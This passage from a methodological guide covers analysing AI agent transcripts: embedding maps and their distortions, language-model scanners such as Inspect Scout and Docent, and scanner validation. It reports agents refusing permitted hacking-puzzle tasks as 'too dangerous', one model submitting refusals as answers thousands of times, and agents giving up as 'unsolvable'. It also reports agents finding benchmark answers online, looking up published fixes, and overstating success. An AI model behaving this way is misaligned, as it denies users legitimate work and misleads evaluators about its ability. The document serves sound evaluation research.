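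The status and progress markers are therefore closer to answers to a belief probe than to measurements. One participant in Sheng and colleagues' study noticed that, under a revised plan, the agents had again found the web address of an article and again failed to get the required information from it. She saw no progress in this, but the system had marked it as progress, apparently because it had not taken into account all the information gathered under the earlier plan. An analyst who read only the top layer would have made the same mistake.

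Sheng and colleagues expect the layers to be harder to fill in systems without a central planner, where a tool might have to infer goals from small steps, perhaps with the help of an observer agent. Smallville has no central planner. Its agents' daily plans would be a natural starting point, but a display built from them would leave out the agents who were interested in Isabella's party but never planned to go.

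### A map of 103 papers

An analyst can map outputs without choosing groups in advance. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) uses a map to study the output of FARS, an automated system that comes up with research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. FARS started on 12 February 2026 and produced more than 166 papers in over 417 hours. Pal and Mueller turned the first 103 into embeddings and used the t-SNE algorithm to place each paper as a dot, with similar papers close together. Four panels show the papers in the order FARS wrote them (1–25, 26–50, 51–75 and 76–103), with earlier papers in grey. Each dot's colour shows the paper's score from an automated reviewer, and its size shows how rare the paper's keywords are in the collection. An analyst could map agents' posts in the same way, with a panel for each simulated day.

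Later papers spread into areas that had been nearly empty, although Pal and Mueller had expected the dots to form tighter clusters over time. They interpret this spread as a sign that the system kept exploring new directions. They caution that the layout may depend on the embedding model and settings, and is not definitive evidence of how the papers are related. Domain experts have not yet formally evaluated the tool.

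The way the panels were made may also explain part of the result. The grey dots suggest that all four panels share one layout. If t-SNE placed all 103 papers together, the early panels would have empty areas where the later papers go, even if those papers were not especially original. A more direct test would use the full embeddings to find the most similar earlier paper for each new one, and check whether that similarity falls over time.

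### What a flat map distorts

No flat map can preserve all the distances between lists of 1,536 numbers, so each algorithm sacrifices something. t-SNE and a newer method called UMAP concentrate on keeping neighbours together. For every item i, t-SNE turns its distances to the other items into shares that add up to 1:

share of j = exp(−D(i, j) / 2σ²) / (sum of exp(−D(i, m) / 2σ²) over all other items m)

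D is the squared distance between two items. The program adjusts σ separately for each item so that all items have about the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves the dots until their closeness on the page matches the shares as well as possible.

Only differences between squared distances affect the shares. Adding 100 to every D shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the shares stay the same. For example, an item might have two neighbours at distances 1 and 2, one twice as far away as the other. Their squared distances are 1 and 4, which become 101 and 104 after the addition. One neighbour is then only about 1.5 per cent further away than the other, but t-SNE would draw the same map.

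Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that any map with well-separated clusters could also have come from data in which the clusters are barely separate. To demonstrate this, they altered a real dataset of 2,638 cells until its clusters were much weaker, and the new map was practically indistinguishable from the original map.

Outliers (items unlike all the others) are an even bigger problem for someone looking for a rare statement. An item's shares add up to 1 even if it is far from everything, so t-SNE still gives it neighbours and has to place it fairly near them. Bergam and colleagues prove that there is a limit to how isolated a dot can look, whatever the data, and in practice dots rarely come close to it. When they mapped 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest. Principal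 component analysis (PCA), an older method that plots data along the two directions in which they vary most, kept most of the frauds apart. The researchers also added 1,100 far-off points to the embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles. The five news topics looked as distinct on the t-SNE map as before, with no visible sign that a third of the points belonged to none of them.

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, come to a different conclusion about outliers. They reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis tools and used earlier evaluations to decide which tasks each method suits. They rate t-SNE and UMAP as good for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers. The rating for outliers is based mainly on a user study in which both methods did better than PCA. The two results are probably compatible, because Jeon and colleagues count judging whether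 a dot belongs to a nearby cluster as part of finding outliers, and a map can help with that even if it misrepresents how far away an extreme item is. However, the fraud example is more relevant to rare statements, and it would be unwise to rely on a map to find them.

There is less disagreement about distance and size. Jeon and colleagues rate both methods as unsuitable for judging how far apart two clusters are, how dense they are or how cleanly they separate. If Sam's supporters and opponents form two clusters on a map, a wide gap between them does not show that the town is polarised, and a compact cluster does not show that its members agree more closely than those of a sprawling one. Such misreadings are common in published work, and over 40 per cent of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

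The maps can also change from one run to the next. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. For some datasets, the number of visible clusters varied between runs. Stable maps could also be misleading. A random cloud of points with no groups in it produced nearly the same map every time, with meaningless dense and sparse patches. They propose aligning many maps and plotting each item at its median position. They also add a little random noise to the data before each run to expose patterns that are stable but false. Noise of 1 or 5 per cent reduced these patterns with little effect on the maps' overall quality.

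*Cluster and then Embed* (2025) instead proposes finding the clusters first, mapping each one separately, and then arranging them so that the distances between clusters have some meaning.

Maps are still useful as a source of hypotheses that researchers then test by other means, as de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*. Some of them had found clusters of retracted papers on a map of abstracts without looking for them. The team also argues that sorting data into clusters can distort it even more than a map does, because it forces items into separate groups even where the data vary smoothly. An analyst who replaces an unreliable map with a list of themes may therefore only make the distortion harder to see.

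### Choosing the settings

The right granularity, or size of unit, depends on the question. The people Lu and colleagues consulted while designing AgentLens wanted broad summaries for studying relationships over a long period, and individual operations for studying how an agent carried out a task. Later users also asked to control what went into the summaries, and one had no interest in where the agents were. Including location can affect where the cuts fall, because a walk from the café to the park can look like a bigger change than a change of opinion. An analyst who studies opinions should probably remove location from the text before computing the embeddings.

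Lowering the similarity threshold brings more relevant items into a cluster, but also more irrelevant ones. The right value depends on the embedding model and the kind of text, so a threshold that worked for judges' reasons at Google may not work for small talk in Smallville. The analyst can read a few dozen items just above and just below the threshold and adjust it if too many are on the wrong side. The analyst can also check whether the main finding holds at a slightly different threshold.

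Labels can stay fixed or change with the data. LLM Comparator lets users generate a new set for whatever items they have filtered, so the labels fit the selection well. But if a tool regenerates the labels for each simulated day, an apparent rise in criticism of Sam may only mean that the model defined "criticism" more broadly on the later day. Comparisons over time need a fixed list, although such a list has no category for anything new. Pal and Mueller made one for the flaws that reviewers found in FARS's papers. They used a model to extract the flaws from the reviews, then checked them and standardised the categories before plotting how often each one occurred.

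### Signs of a bad summary

A large or growing "other" group is one warning that the categories may not fit the outputs. In Pal and Mueller's chart of research themes, "Other Topics" was a persistent part of the output, which they take as evidence that the system kept exploring. It could also mean that the list of themes didn't fit the papers very well, and someone would have to read the papers in that group to find out.

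Opposite opinions in the same cluster suggest that the embeddings reflect topic or wording rather than stance. If a cluster disappears when the analyst reruns the map, adds a little noise or regenerates the labels, it may be an artefact of the method. If a summary reports progress or agreement that the original records don't support, it may simply repeat an agent's own account.

A rare statement inside a large cluster is the hardest problem to notice, because the overview looks normal. The analyst can sort each cluster by similarity to its label and read the items at the bottom, where a misplaced remark is most likely to be. Items that joined no cluster also need to be read. The analyst can then use the full embeddings to calculate how far each item is from its nearest neighbour, and read the most isolated ones wherever they appear on the map. It also helps to plant a few invented remarks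 in a copy of the data, such as an agent's confession that it stole from the pharmacy, and see whether they can be found from the overview. If they can't, real remarks of the same kind are probably missing from it too.

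## Flagging outputs with a language model and checking the flags

An overview suits an analyst who doesn't yet know what to look for. Someone who wants every remark in which a Smallville agent contradicts its own recorded belief can instead use a scanner, a program that goes through all the transcripts and labels the places where this happens. The simplest scanners search for words. They cost little to run and give the same answer every time, but "I never trusted Sam" and "he won't be getting my vote" can express the same opinion without sharing a useful search term. Many scanners therefore ask a language model a question about the text.

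### From a question to a flag

UK AISI worked with the developer Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, a free tool for flagging outputs with a language model. According to AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, it comes with ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and calls to tools that don't exist. Analysts can also write their own scanners.

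*LLM Scanner*, a page of the manual for Meridian Labs' tool Scout, shows how Scout handles one question. The analyst writes "Did the assistant refuse the user's request?" and chooses the form of the answer: yes or no, a number, free text, labels from a list, or a form with several fields. Scout puts the question into a standard prompt, after the transcript, whose messages are numbered (M1, M2, etc.), and before a request for an explanation that cites message numbers. The model must put its answer alone on the last line.

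In the manual's example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant declines. The scanning model outputs an explanation that places the refusal in M2, followed by the answer "yes". Scout saves the explanation and stores the answer as a value that the analyst can count and filter. It also turns "M2" into a link to that message. In the viewer, the analyst can open a result, read the explanation and click the link to see the original message. The link matters more than the explanation, because a fluent explanation can be wrong and the analyst can settle the question by reading the message.

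A scanner can only check what is in its prompt. By default, Scout leaves out system messages, where many programs put an agent's role description, so a scanner checking whether an agent has stayed in its role may not have that description. Contradictions are even harder to detect, because a scanner that reads only the conversation in which Tom praises Sam Moore to John will find nothing odd in it. Stein, Brown and colleagues make the same point about safety audits, where judges that read one transcript at a time miss failures visible only across several. Scout's prompts can include extra data, so an analyst could put the speaker's latest belief-probe answer or stored stance next to each utterance and ask whether the two conflict.

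### Seven steps

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) collects the practices of several groups that test AI models. Its running example is a set of agents that attempted 40 hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and did worse than expected.

1. Define the purpose. Here it was to find out whether the scores could be trusted.
2. Put the transcripts in a database and remove incomplete runs.
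3. Read some of them, including long and short ones, successes and failures, and successes that came suspiciously fast. The researchers found agents declining steps as "too dangerous". A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" caught a few such cases but missed refusals in other words.
4. Turn the broad question into signals that someone could point to in a transcript. "Can I trust the scores?" became a question about refusals, both open ones and cases where an agent quietly avoids the task.
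5. Build the scanner. This one had four labels: no refusal, partial, indirect and critical. It read whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials the scanning model sometimes carried on with the puzzle instead of grading it, so the researchers made its instructions clearer.
6. Validate the scanner against labels that people have assigned.
7. Use the results, for instance to rerun the refused tasks or to test whether refusals predict failure.

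Dubois and colleagues also advise asking for the explanation before the label, giving examples of what does and doesn't count, and including an "other" label for unforeseen cases. They suggest splitting long transcripts, since models often miss material in the middle. They admit that much of this advice comes from informal experience, and that few studies have compared the alternatives.

### Labels that people assign

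Analysts validate a scanner by having people label a sample of transcripts and comparing those labels with the scanner's. The sample should include examples of every label, borderline cases, and items the scanner did not flag. Without unflagged items, the comparison can reveal false alarms but not misses. Ideally, the annotators don't know the scanner's labels or what the researchers hope to find.

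One researcher labelled the validation set for the refusal scanner, on the grounds that refusal is fairly objective. The comparison between the scanner and these labels used 400 samples. The scanner's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, was 0.998 for detecting whether the agent refused. It chose the right one of the four labels 99 per cent of the time. Two problems weaken these results. Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the scanning model but give the scores for Sonnet 4, although they warn elsewhere that changing the model requires a new validation. They also noticed during the review that some agents had abandoned puzzles by declaring them unsolvable, so they widened the definition of an indirect refusal and ran the scanner on the same validation set again. This is a sensible way to improve a scanner, but a fair test of the improved version needs transcripts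 that were not used in the revision.

Checking for contradictions of belief would take more than one annotator, because annotators can disagree about what counts as a contradiction. Suppose Tom is recorded as believing that Sam would make a bad mayor, and he tells John that Sam has been working hard in the community. One annotator might mark this as a contradiction because Tom is praising a man he opposes, while another might not, because someone can work hard and still make a bad mayor.

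Raw agreement between annotators is misleading when the feature is rare. Say two people each label 100 utterances and each marks 10 as contradictions, but only 5 of these are the same. They agree on 90 utterances, which sounds good. But if each had marked 10 at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Fleiss's kappa, one of the measures that Dubois and colleagues recommend, removes the agreement expected from chance:

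kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Perfect agreement would give 1 and chance would give 0, so these two annotators are closer to chance than to perfect agreement. The next step is to read the ten disputed utterances and look for a pattern. If most involve praise for someone the speaker opposes, the scanner's instructions need a rule about praise, and the annotators should label a new batch using that rule. Some disputes will remain under any rule. A majority vote then gives the analyst one label per utterance, but the margin is also worth recording, since there is little reason to expect a scanner to be right about cases on which careful readers disagree.

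### 6,390 attempts at hacking puzzles

In 2025, UK AISI published a study of what agent transcripts contained besides scores. Agents built on nine models had attempted each of 71 hacking puzzles ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts, many over 10,000 words long. In each puzzle, the agent had to find and submit a hidden string of text. The newest models from two unnamed developers each solved 55 per cent of the puzzles at least once.

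The researchers first read failed attempts at ten puzzles. They then counted the messages in each transcript, which revealed the worst fault. About 30 per cent of the transcripts from one model, B4, were around 800 messages long, and in those transcripts 95 per cent of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically submitted these refusals as answers, using the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, so its score could not be used to measure its ability. A keyword search found a stock refusal in 10 per cent of the transcripts of another model, B5, and a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31 per cent.

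Other faults were less obvious. The agents were supposed to use a tool at every turn, but three models did so in fewer than 75 per cent of their messages. Two others hardly used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to "high".

Models also had typical ways of failing. One kept switching between approaches, another repeated itself, and two became long-winded and incoherent. Several gave up, including one whose message began "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration" and then explained that the necessary files were missing.

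To measure how common resignation was, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1, read one message at a time and judge whether it contained a given statement or its equivalent, such as that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. On ten unsolved puzzles, three models made that statement, asked for more information or told the user what to do in 20 to 60 per cent of their messages. The two newest models almost never did any of these. The researchers had first tried scanning whole transcripts at once, but the results were less reliable. Some analyses, like that of Dubois and colleagues, need the whole transcript to show whether an agent changed course. One compromise is to scan each message together with the few before it.

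These scans are the weakest part of the study because they covered only a small share of the transcripts, and the researchers spot-checked the results without measuring how often the scanner was wrong. Cost was one obstacle to scanning more of them. Checking a single statement in 90 long transcripts cost about £30, so checking it in all 6,390 could have cost around £2,100.

The scanner's instructions would also need to change before anyone used them to study beliefs. They were to mark a statement as present even if the same message contradicted it. That is reasonable for finding signs of resignation, but an agent who says that some people call Sam out of touch, and then disagrees with them, could be counted as one of Sam's critics. For studying beliefs, the model should mark a statement only if the speaker endorses it.

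### Docent and the reading of benchmarks

*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the research group Transluce that scans runs and groups the results to give an overview. An analyst might select the failed runs, describe a problem in ordinary words and have a language model look for it in each run. The tool then clusters the matches, so that a hundred separate complaints about missing files are grouped under a few common causes.

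Describing what to flag is often the hard part. Transluce's *Rubric Refinement* notes that "cheating" is easier to recognise than to define, and that model judges take instructions literally and apply them inconsistently. Docent therefore offered an assistant that read a sample of transcripts and drafted a rubric, a set of rules for deciding what counts. It asked the analyst about ambiguous cases and revised the rules. If the analyst marked labels as wrong, it proposed a rewrite to correct them. For "agents who say what they don't believe", the analyst would have to decide whether polite exaggeration counts and how to label an agent whose belief changed between the probe and the conversation.

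By November 2026 Transluce no longer recommended this as the main way to work. A coding agent now writes the whole analysis as a short program, which Docent displays as a series of steps. Query steps select and count records. Reading steps give the selected records to a language model with a prompt, and later steps can use the answers. *Introducing Analysis Plans* (Transluce, 2026) explains that the steps are displayed because coding agents misread data, make unjustified assumptions or pick convenient examples, and readers can't see this in the finished report. In a demonstration, the plan selected 200 successful runs on a programming benchmark and had GPT-5.5 look for cheating in each.

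A person can approve each reading step before it runs, although a setting allows the steps to run without approval. The final report cites the runs behind its claims, but according to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, a step can cite only what it received directly. If one step summarises 100 transcripts and the next groups the summaries, the second can cite a summary but not the transcript behind it, so the analyst has to trace the claim back through the plan. Even with a clear plan, people still have to label runs themselves to check whether the reading model labelled them correctly.

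Docent has changed how people interpret several benchmarks. In an early case, Transluce used it to find that agents attempting a set of hacking tasks were calling software packages that weren't installed. Installing them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6 to 78 per cent, so the original score partly reflected the test setup as well as the model's ability.

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used Docent to analyze the logs from four. One of these, TAU-bench, tests agents on airline customer service. Its official code included an agent whose prompt contained worked examples, and Docent's analysis revealed that some of these were tasks from the benchmark itself. The team excluded all results from that agent, although they had already paid for the runs. On another benchmark, they found eight cases in which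 an agent had located the answers online. They read a sample of the flagged logs to see how many flags were correct, but did not measure how many cases Docent had missed, because misses are harder to check.

An analyst can sometimes confirm flags by changing the conditions. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain audited another programming benchmark and found that one model had looked up the published fix in 63 per cent of its successes. When Jain's team blocked the places where the model could find the fixes, its score dropped sharply, which is much better evidence than the flags alone.

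### What 239 flags are worth

In a hypothetical run of 10,000 utterances, 50 contradict the speaker's recorded belief. A scanner catches 80 per cent of these contradictions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other utterances.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the belief | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Doesn't contradict it | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

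Recall is the share of real contradictions that the scanner finds, here 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 40 out of 239, or 17 per cent. Most flags are false, even though the scanner wrongly flags only 2 per cent of utterances without a contradiction, because those utterances far outnumber the contradictions. An analyst who charted the flags by agent would mostly be charting errors. The flags are still useful as a reading list, since someone can read 239 utterances in an afternoon and find 40 of the 50 contradictions.

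Validation results can hide this problem. When tested on 100 contradictions and 100 ordinary remarks, the same scanner flags 80 of the contradictions and 2 of the ordinary remarks, so its precision is 98 per cent. Scout's headline figure is balanced accuracy, which Meridian Labs' *Workflow* defines as the average of recall and the share of negative items correctly left unflagged. This scanner's balanced accuracy is 89 per cent in both the test and the full run, even though most flags in the full run are false. Adding extra rare cases to the test set is a good way to measure recall. To estimate precision, the analyst should read a random sample of the flags from the real data.

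One way to reduce false flags is to require a minimum level of confidence. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation describes using three models to look for cheating, each of which rates its confidence from 1 to 10. It reports a case only if the average is at least 5. A higher threshold would remove more false alarms, but also more real cases. Very low false alarm rates seem possible. In Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, carefully built judges found severe overstatement of success in only 0.1 per cent of the group's own 3,627 transcripts, so the false alarm rate could not have been higher than that even if every one of those verdicts was wrong.

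The ten missed contradictions are harder to deal with, because they are somewhere among 9,761 unflagged utterances. If the analyst reads 300 of these at random, the chance of meeting even one is about 27 per cent:

1 − (1 − 300/9,761)^10 ≈ 0.27

So the analyst will probably find nothing, which would prove little. If there were 96 missed contradictions, a sample of 300 would still contain none about 5 per cent of the time, so by the usual 95 per cent standard a clean sample only rules out more than about 96 misses. With 40 found and up to 96 missed, recall could be as low as 29 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten missed contradictions, the analyst would have to read about 2,500 unflagged utterances, a quarter of the run.

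Searching where misses are likely is usually more efficient. The analyst can run a second scanner with a much broader question, such as whether the speaker expresses any opinion about Sam, and read the remarks that only the second scanner flags. The analyst can also plant contradictions and count how many the first scanner catches. If it catches 40 out of 50, its recall for remarks of that kind is probably between 67 and 89 per cent. This estimate is likely to be too high, however, because planted contradictions may be more blatant than those that arise in a run.

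Finally, suppose the analyst reads every flag and all of them are false. If recall is 80 per cent and each miss is independent of the others, the scanner would miss both of two contradictions only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so the run probably contains one at most. But misses tend to come in groups. A scanner that doesn't recognise sarcasm will miss every sarcastic remark, however many there are.

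A finding of "no contradictions" therefore depends on the search as well as on the agents. To make it informative, the analyst has to report the question the scanner was given, its recall, the kind of cases used to measure that recall, and how many unflagged items somebody read. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave this sort of account of a dataset of agent runs. People had reviewed 2,690 runs. METR believed the other 8,229 were harmless but estimated that 6 per cent of them, or nearly 500, had the wrong label. It used only the reviewed runs for its published monitoring results.

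## Linking an overview to the agents' own words

A cluster or a flag only points to text that the analyst still has to read. If most of the flags in a Smallville run belong to Tom and fall on one evening, the analyst will want to read Tom's remarks from that evening, the replies he got and, if possible, the prompts behind them. With linked views this takes a few clicks. But each click may change what a chart counts, which can make the chart easy to misread.

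### What happens after a click

When the simulation writes its log, it gives every utterance an identifier, such as u-2107. A timeline shows that utterance as a tick, a diagram of who talks to whom counts it towards the line between two agents, a bar chart of topics adds it to a bar, and a text panel prints its words. All four displays use the same identifier, so the program can find the utterance in any of them.

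A selection is a set of identifiers. When the analyst drags the mouse across an evening on the timeline, the program sends the identifiers of everything said that evening to the other displays, which then redraw. They can highlight the selected items, keeping the rest visible for comparison, or hide the rest. *Painting Multiple Views*, an early account of this design, describes a system in which mouse input to one display changes the colour or size stored with the underlying object, and every display of that object then redraws.

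Linking displays that show different kinds of item takes an extra step. A click on Tom's name selects an agent, but the text panel contains utterances, so the program has to look up every utterance whose speaker is Tom. Database programmers call this a join. *Snap-Together Visualization*, a system by Chris North and Ben Shneiderman, let people link displays through joins without writing code. In an agent simulation, the same kind of lookup can lead from an utterance to the prompt that produced it, if the log links the two.

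With several filters, the program keeps only the items that pass all of them:

visible items = topic set ∩ time set ∩ speaker set

Selecting several values within one filter usually widens the results. If the analyst ticks both Tom and Isabella, the text panel lists utterances by either. Shneiderman (1996) points out in *The Eyes Have It* that "and" in everyday English can differ from the logical "and". Someone who asks for the employees who live in New York and Boston wants both groups, but a logical "and" returns only people who live in both cities. Similarly, a logical "and" would return nothing for "what Tom and Isabella said", since each utterance has one speaker.

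This scheme can't express every request, such as one for Tom's remarks about the election together with all of Isabella's remarks. Shneiderman thinks a quick series of simple filters is adequate in many situations. For harder cases, he and a colleague drew filters as pipes with water flowing through them, where parallel pipes meant "or". All 20 people who tested this design preferred it to a text-based one.

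The series has to be quick, though. Shneiderman's target is to redraw within 100 milliseconds, even with tens of thousands of items on the screen. At that speed an analyst can slide a time window along the run and watch conversations form and break up. Becker, Cleveland and Wilks (1987), in *Dynamic Graphics for Data Analysis*, also consider a fast response necessary for such methods to work. A computer can filter thousands of stored labels that fast, but it can't ask a language model a new question about each item in that time. Kahng and colleagues' LLM Comparator therefore has a model write its summaries and cluster labels before the user opens the tool. It filters and sorts in the user's browser and calls the model again only when the user wants a new set of clusters.

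### From 5,000 utterances to 12

In a hypothetical Smallville run, 25 agents produce 5,000 utterances over two days. A scanner has labelled each one by topic. The analyst wants to know what Tom said about the election on the first evening and adds three filters:

| Filters in force | Utterances left |
|---|---|
| None | 5,000 |
| Topic: the election | 400 |
| Topic, and time: 13 February, 5 to 9 pm | 90 |
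| Topic, time, and speaker: Tom | 12 |

The order of the filters changes the intermediate counts but not the final 12 remarks. After the last filter, the timeline has 12 ticks, the conversation diagram has lines from Tom to the two people he talked to, and the text panel has the 12 remarks, which take a minute or two to read.

Those 12 remarks are hard to interpret alone, because the speaker filter hides everything the other agents said. If Tom's remark is "I suppose you're right", the analyst needs to see the line before it. Clicking on a remark should therefore open the whole conversation, including the lines that the filters hide.

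The topic filter is also less reliable than the time and speaker filters, because the program records the time and speaker but a model judges the topic. If the scanner recognises 80 per cent of remarks about the election, and the 12 of Tom's remarks it labelled are all about it, then Tom probably made about 15 such remarks and the analyst is missing three. The analyst can find them by removing the topic filter and reading everything Tom said that evening, which might be 40 remarks.

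Percentages need more care than lists. Suppose the agents made 90 remarks about the election that evening, of which 18 criticised Sam Moore, 27 supported him and 45 were neutral, such as questions about the date of the vote. A chart would show criticism at 20 per cent. If the analyst then hid the neutral remarks to reduce clutter, the chart would show 40 per cent, because the program would be dividing the same 18 critical remarks by 45 instead of 90.

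Both percentages are correct, and the chart may look the same apart from the height of its bars. If the analyst compares the filtered chart with an unfiltered chart of the next evening's conversation, criticism of Sam will seem to have halved even if the mix of remarks is the same. With a speaker filter, if 6 of Tom's 12 remarks are critical, the chart would show 50 per cent, which an analyst could mistake for the figure for the whole town. A label such as "18 of 45 shown, 90 before this filter" would prevent most of these mistakes and take up very little space.

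### Brushes, overviews and an experiment

Linked views are older than language models. *Brushing Scatterplots* (Becker and Cleveland, 1987) uses a grid of scatterplots, one for every pair of variables in a dataset. When the analyst moved a rectangle, called the brush, over one plot, the points under it changed in every plot. The brush could highlight points in two ways, label them or delete them. The analyst could choose whether these changes lasted after the brush moved on, and could also use the brush to undo earlier changes.

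If each point were a Smallville agent, the analyst could brush the most talkative agents in one plot and see in another whether they had unusual views of Sam. The method works well for numbers because a point's position contains everything the analyst wants to know about it. But when a point represents a conversation, its position is only a summary, so the analyst still has to open the conversation.

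Shneiderman's paper adds the steps that lead to an individual item. His rule, which he had rediscovered in many projects, is "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". Once the filters have left a few dozen items, he writes, it should be easy to browse the details. He also wanted tools to record the user's steps and save a selection with the settings that produced it, which few prototypes did at the time. Both features are valuable for agent transcripts, because a claim about Tom's 12 remarks is much easier to check if the reader can restore the same filters.

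Shneiderman called his overview-first rule a starting point, and following it isn't always the fastest way to find something. In his example, a visitor who knows the name New Orleans but not its location may do better with an alphabetical list than with a map. Likewise, an analyst who already knows which word to look for can start with a search.

Wang Baldonado, Woodruff and Kuchinsky (2000) offered eight guidelines for systems with multiple views, after finding little earlier advice on designing them. They drew on a workshop discussion and their own experience of building such systems, so the guidelines are expert opinion rather than experimental results.

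North and Shneiderman tested the idea in two studies of *Snap-Together Visualization*. In one, people who were used to working with data quickly learned to build their own linked displays. In the other, North and Shneiderman compared an overview linked to a detail view with a detail view alone and with unlinked views. Users performed 30 to 80 per cent better with the linked pair on most tasks.

That is a large improvement, but the range covers both comparisons, so it doesn't separate the benefit of the link from the benefit of having an overview. The result is good evidence that links help people find Tom's remarks faster, but it provides little evidence about whether they will judge his opinion correctly once they read them.

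Links also let a display cover more data. According to Fredrikson, North and colleagues, in *Temporal, Geographical and Categorical Aggregations Viewed through Coordinated Displays*, a display typically becomes crowded at a few thousand points. They grouped records of highway incidents and linked a display of the groups to a display of their contents. If an overview has room for 1,000 groups and the second display can list 1,000 items from the selected group, the pair covers a million items. But the user sees only one group's contents at a time and has to choose that group from a summary.

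### Following the party

AgentLens, the tool that divides each agent's day into stretches of similar behaviour, has three linked views. The Outline View draws each agent as a coloured curve, with time on the horizontal axis and locations on the vertical axis. When agents interact, their curves move closer together and the program fills the space between them. Clicking on a curve opens that moment in the Agent View, where the user can expand it into tasks and then into single operations, such as storing a memory or calling the language model. The Monitor View replays the town and jumps to whichever agent and time the user has selected in another view.

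Lu and colleagues demonstrate the views with Isabella's Valentine's Day party. The user has written the party into Isabella's description and wants to see how the news spreads on 13 February.

1. The user searches for "party". The Outline View highlights the moments when agents formed memories containing that word.
2. Following Isabella's curve, the user finds that the news spreads mainly through her conversations.
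3. One highlight falls in a conversation without Isabella, between Ayesha Khan and John Smith. The user opens it and reads that Ayesha is the one passing on the news.
4. Ayesha's description, in the Agent View, doesn't mention a party, so she must have heard about it during the run.
5. The user expands the moment when Ayesha starts the conversation and selects one of her program's decisions. The tool suggests an earlier talk with Isabella as a probable source.
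6. Back in the Outline View, the user opens that earlier conversation. In it, Isabella invites Ayesha to help prepare the party.

The news therefore went from Isabella to Ayesha to John, and the user has read both conversations. The fifth step relies on an automatic guess about causes, drawn as a line on a diagram. In the sixth step, the link back to the conversation lets the user replace that plausible guess with the agents' own words.

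Sam had overheard Isabella and Giorgio talking about the party but hadn't joined in, and the views also helped the user find out why. The Monitor View confirmed that all three were in the same room. The user then opened the decision that had kept Sam out of the conversation and found the prompt behind it. The prompt described Sam as a friend of Isabella's who didn't know Giorgio very well, and noted that Isabella and Giorgio were already talking. The model answered that Sam should not join in. The prompt is the exact text the model received, so drill-down can go no further without inspecting the model's internals.

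A keyword search for "party" misses other wordings, such as "the get-together at the café", and in a town with an election it might also return mentions of political parties. The user still has to read the text to learn whether an agent intends to go.

The Outline View is also limited in how many agents it can show clearly. Lu and colleagues tried to minimise crossings between the curves, but say that some are hard to avoid and that the problem grows with more agents and longer runs. Twenty-five curves are readable with some practice. For a simulation of 10,000 agents, the view would need to group the agents first and draw curves only for those in a selected group.

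### When, why and how two models differ

LLM Comparator, a Google tool for comparing two models' answers to the same prompts, shows the answers alongside aggregate scores. Before it existed, engineers usually loaded the results into a spreadsheet with one row per prompt, sorted by score, and read the rows with the highest and lowest scores. They had to switch between tools to calculate scores for one type of prompt and then read examples of it.

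The table on the left of the screen has one row per prompt, containing the prompt, both answers, a score and a summary of the judges' reasons. In the panel on the right, Kahng and colleagues organise charts of the whole collection around three questions.

The first question is when one model does better. A chart shows each model's win rate for every category of prompt, such as coding or email writing. If the user clicks on "Coding", the table keeps only the coding prompts. The second question is why the judges prefer one model. The panel lists clusters of their reasons, with counts for each model. If "is more concise" appears far more often in favour of model B, the user has a hypothesis about B's answers.

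The third question is how the answers themselves differ, since the hypothesis still concerns the judges' reasons. The panel lists phrases of up to seven words that are common in one model's answers and rare in the other's. In one case, "Here's an example" appears 150 times in A's answers and 3 times in B's. Users can also write a small function, such as one that counts words or detects bullet points, and the program runs it on every answer. If B's answers aren't shorter, the judges may have meant something else by "concise", or they may have been wrong.

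A single row can hide disagreement too. The score is an average of several judgements on a scale from 1.5 (A is much better) to −1.5 (B is much better), and anything between −0.3 and 0.3 can count as a tie. If four judgements are "A is better", worth 1.0 each, and two are "B is much better", the average is (4 − 3)/6, or about 0.17. The win rate would count this as a tie, although none of the six judgements was a tie and two strongly favoured B. The row links to the six judgements with their full reasons, but users will only see the disagreement if they open a row that looks uninteresting.

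The same layout could show agents' answers to a belief probe, with one row per agent and one column for each of two models. It works less well for conversations, because two runs soon contain different situations and their rows no longer match.

### Three simulation interfaces

Some simulations come with interfaces of their own, and these differ in how close they bring the analyst to the text.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource such as a lake of fish. The lake holds up to 100 tons, and whatever the agents leave doubles each month up to that limit. If the lake starts full, each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. The web interface shows graphs of the catch on one side and the agents' prompts and conversations on the other. If an agent named John suddenly takes 20 tons, the analyst can click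 on that point in the graph and read the exact prompt the model received and its answer.

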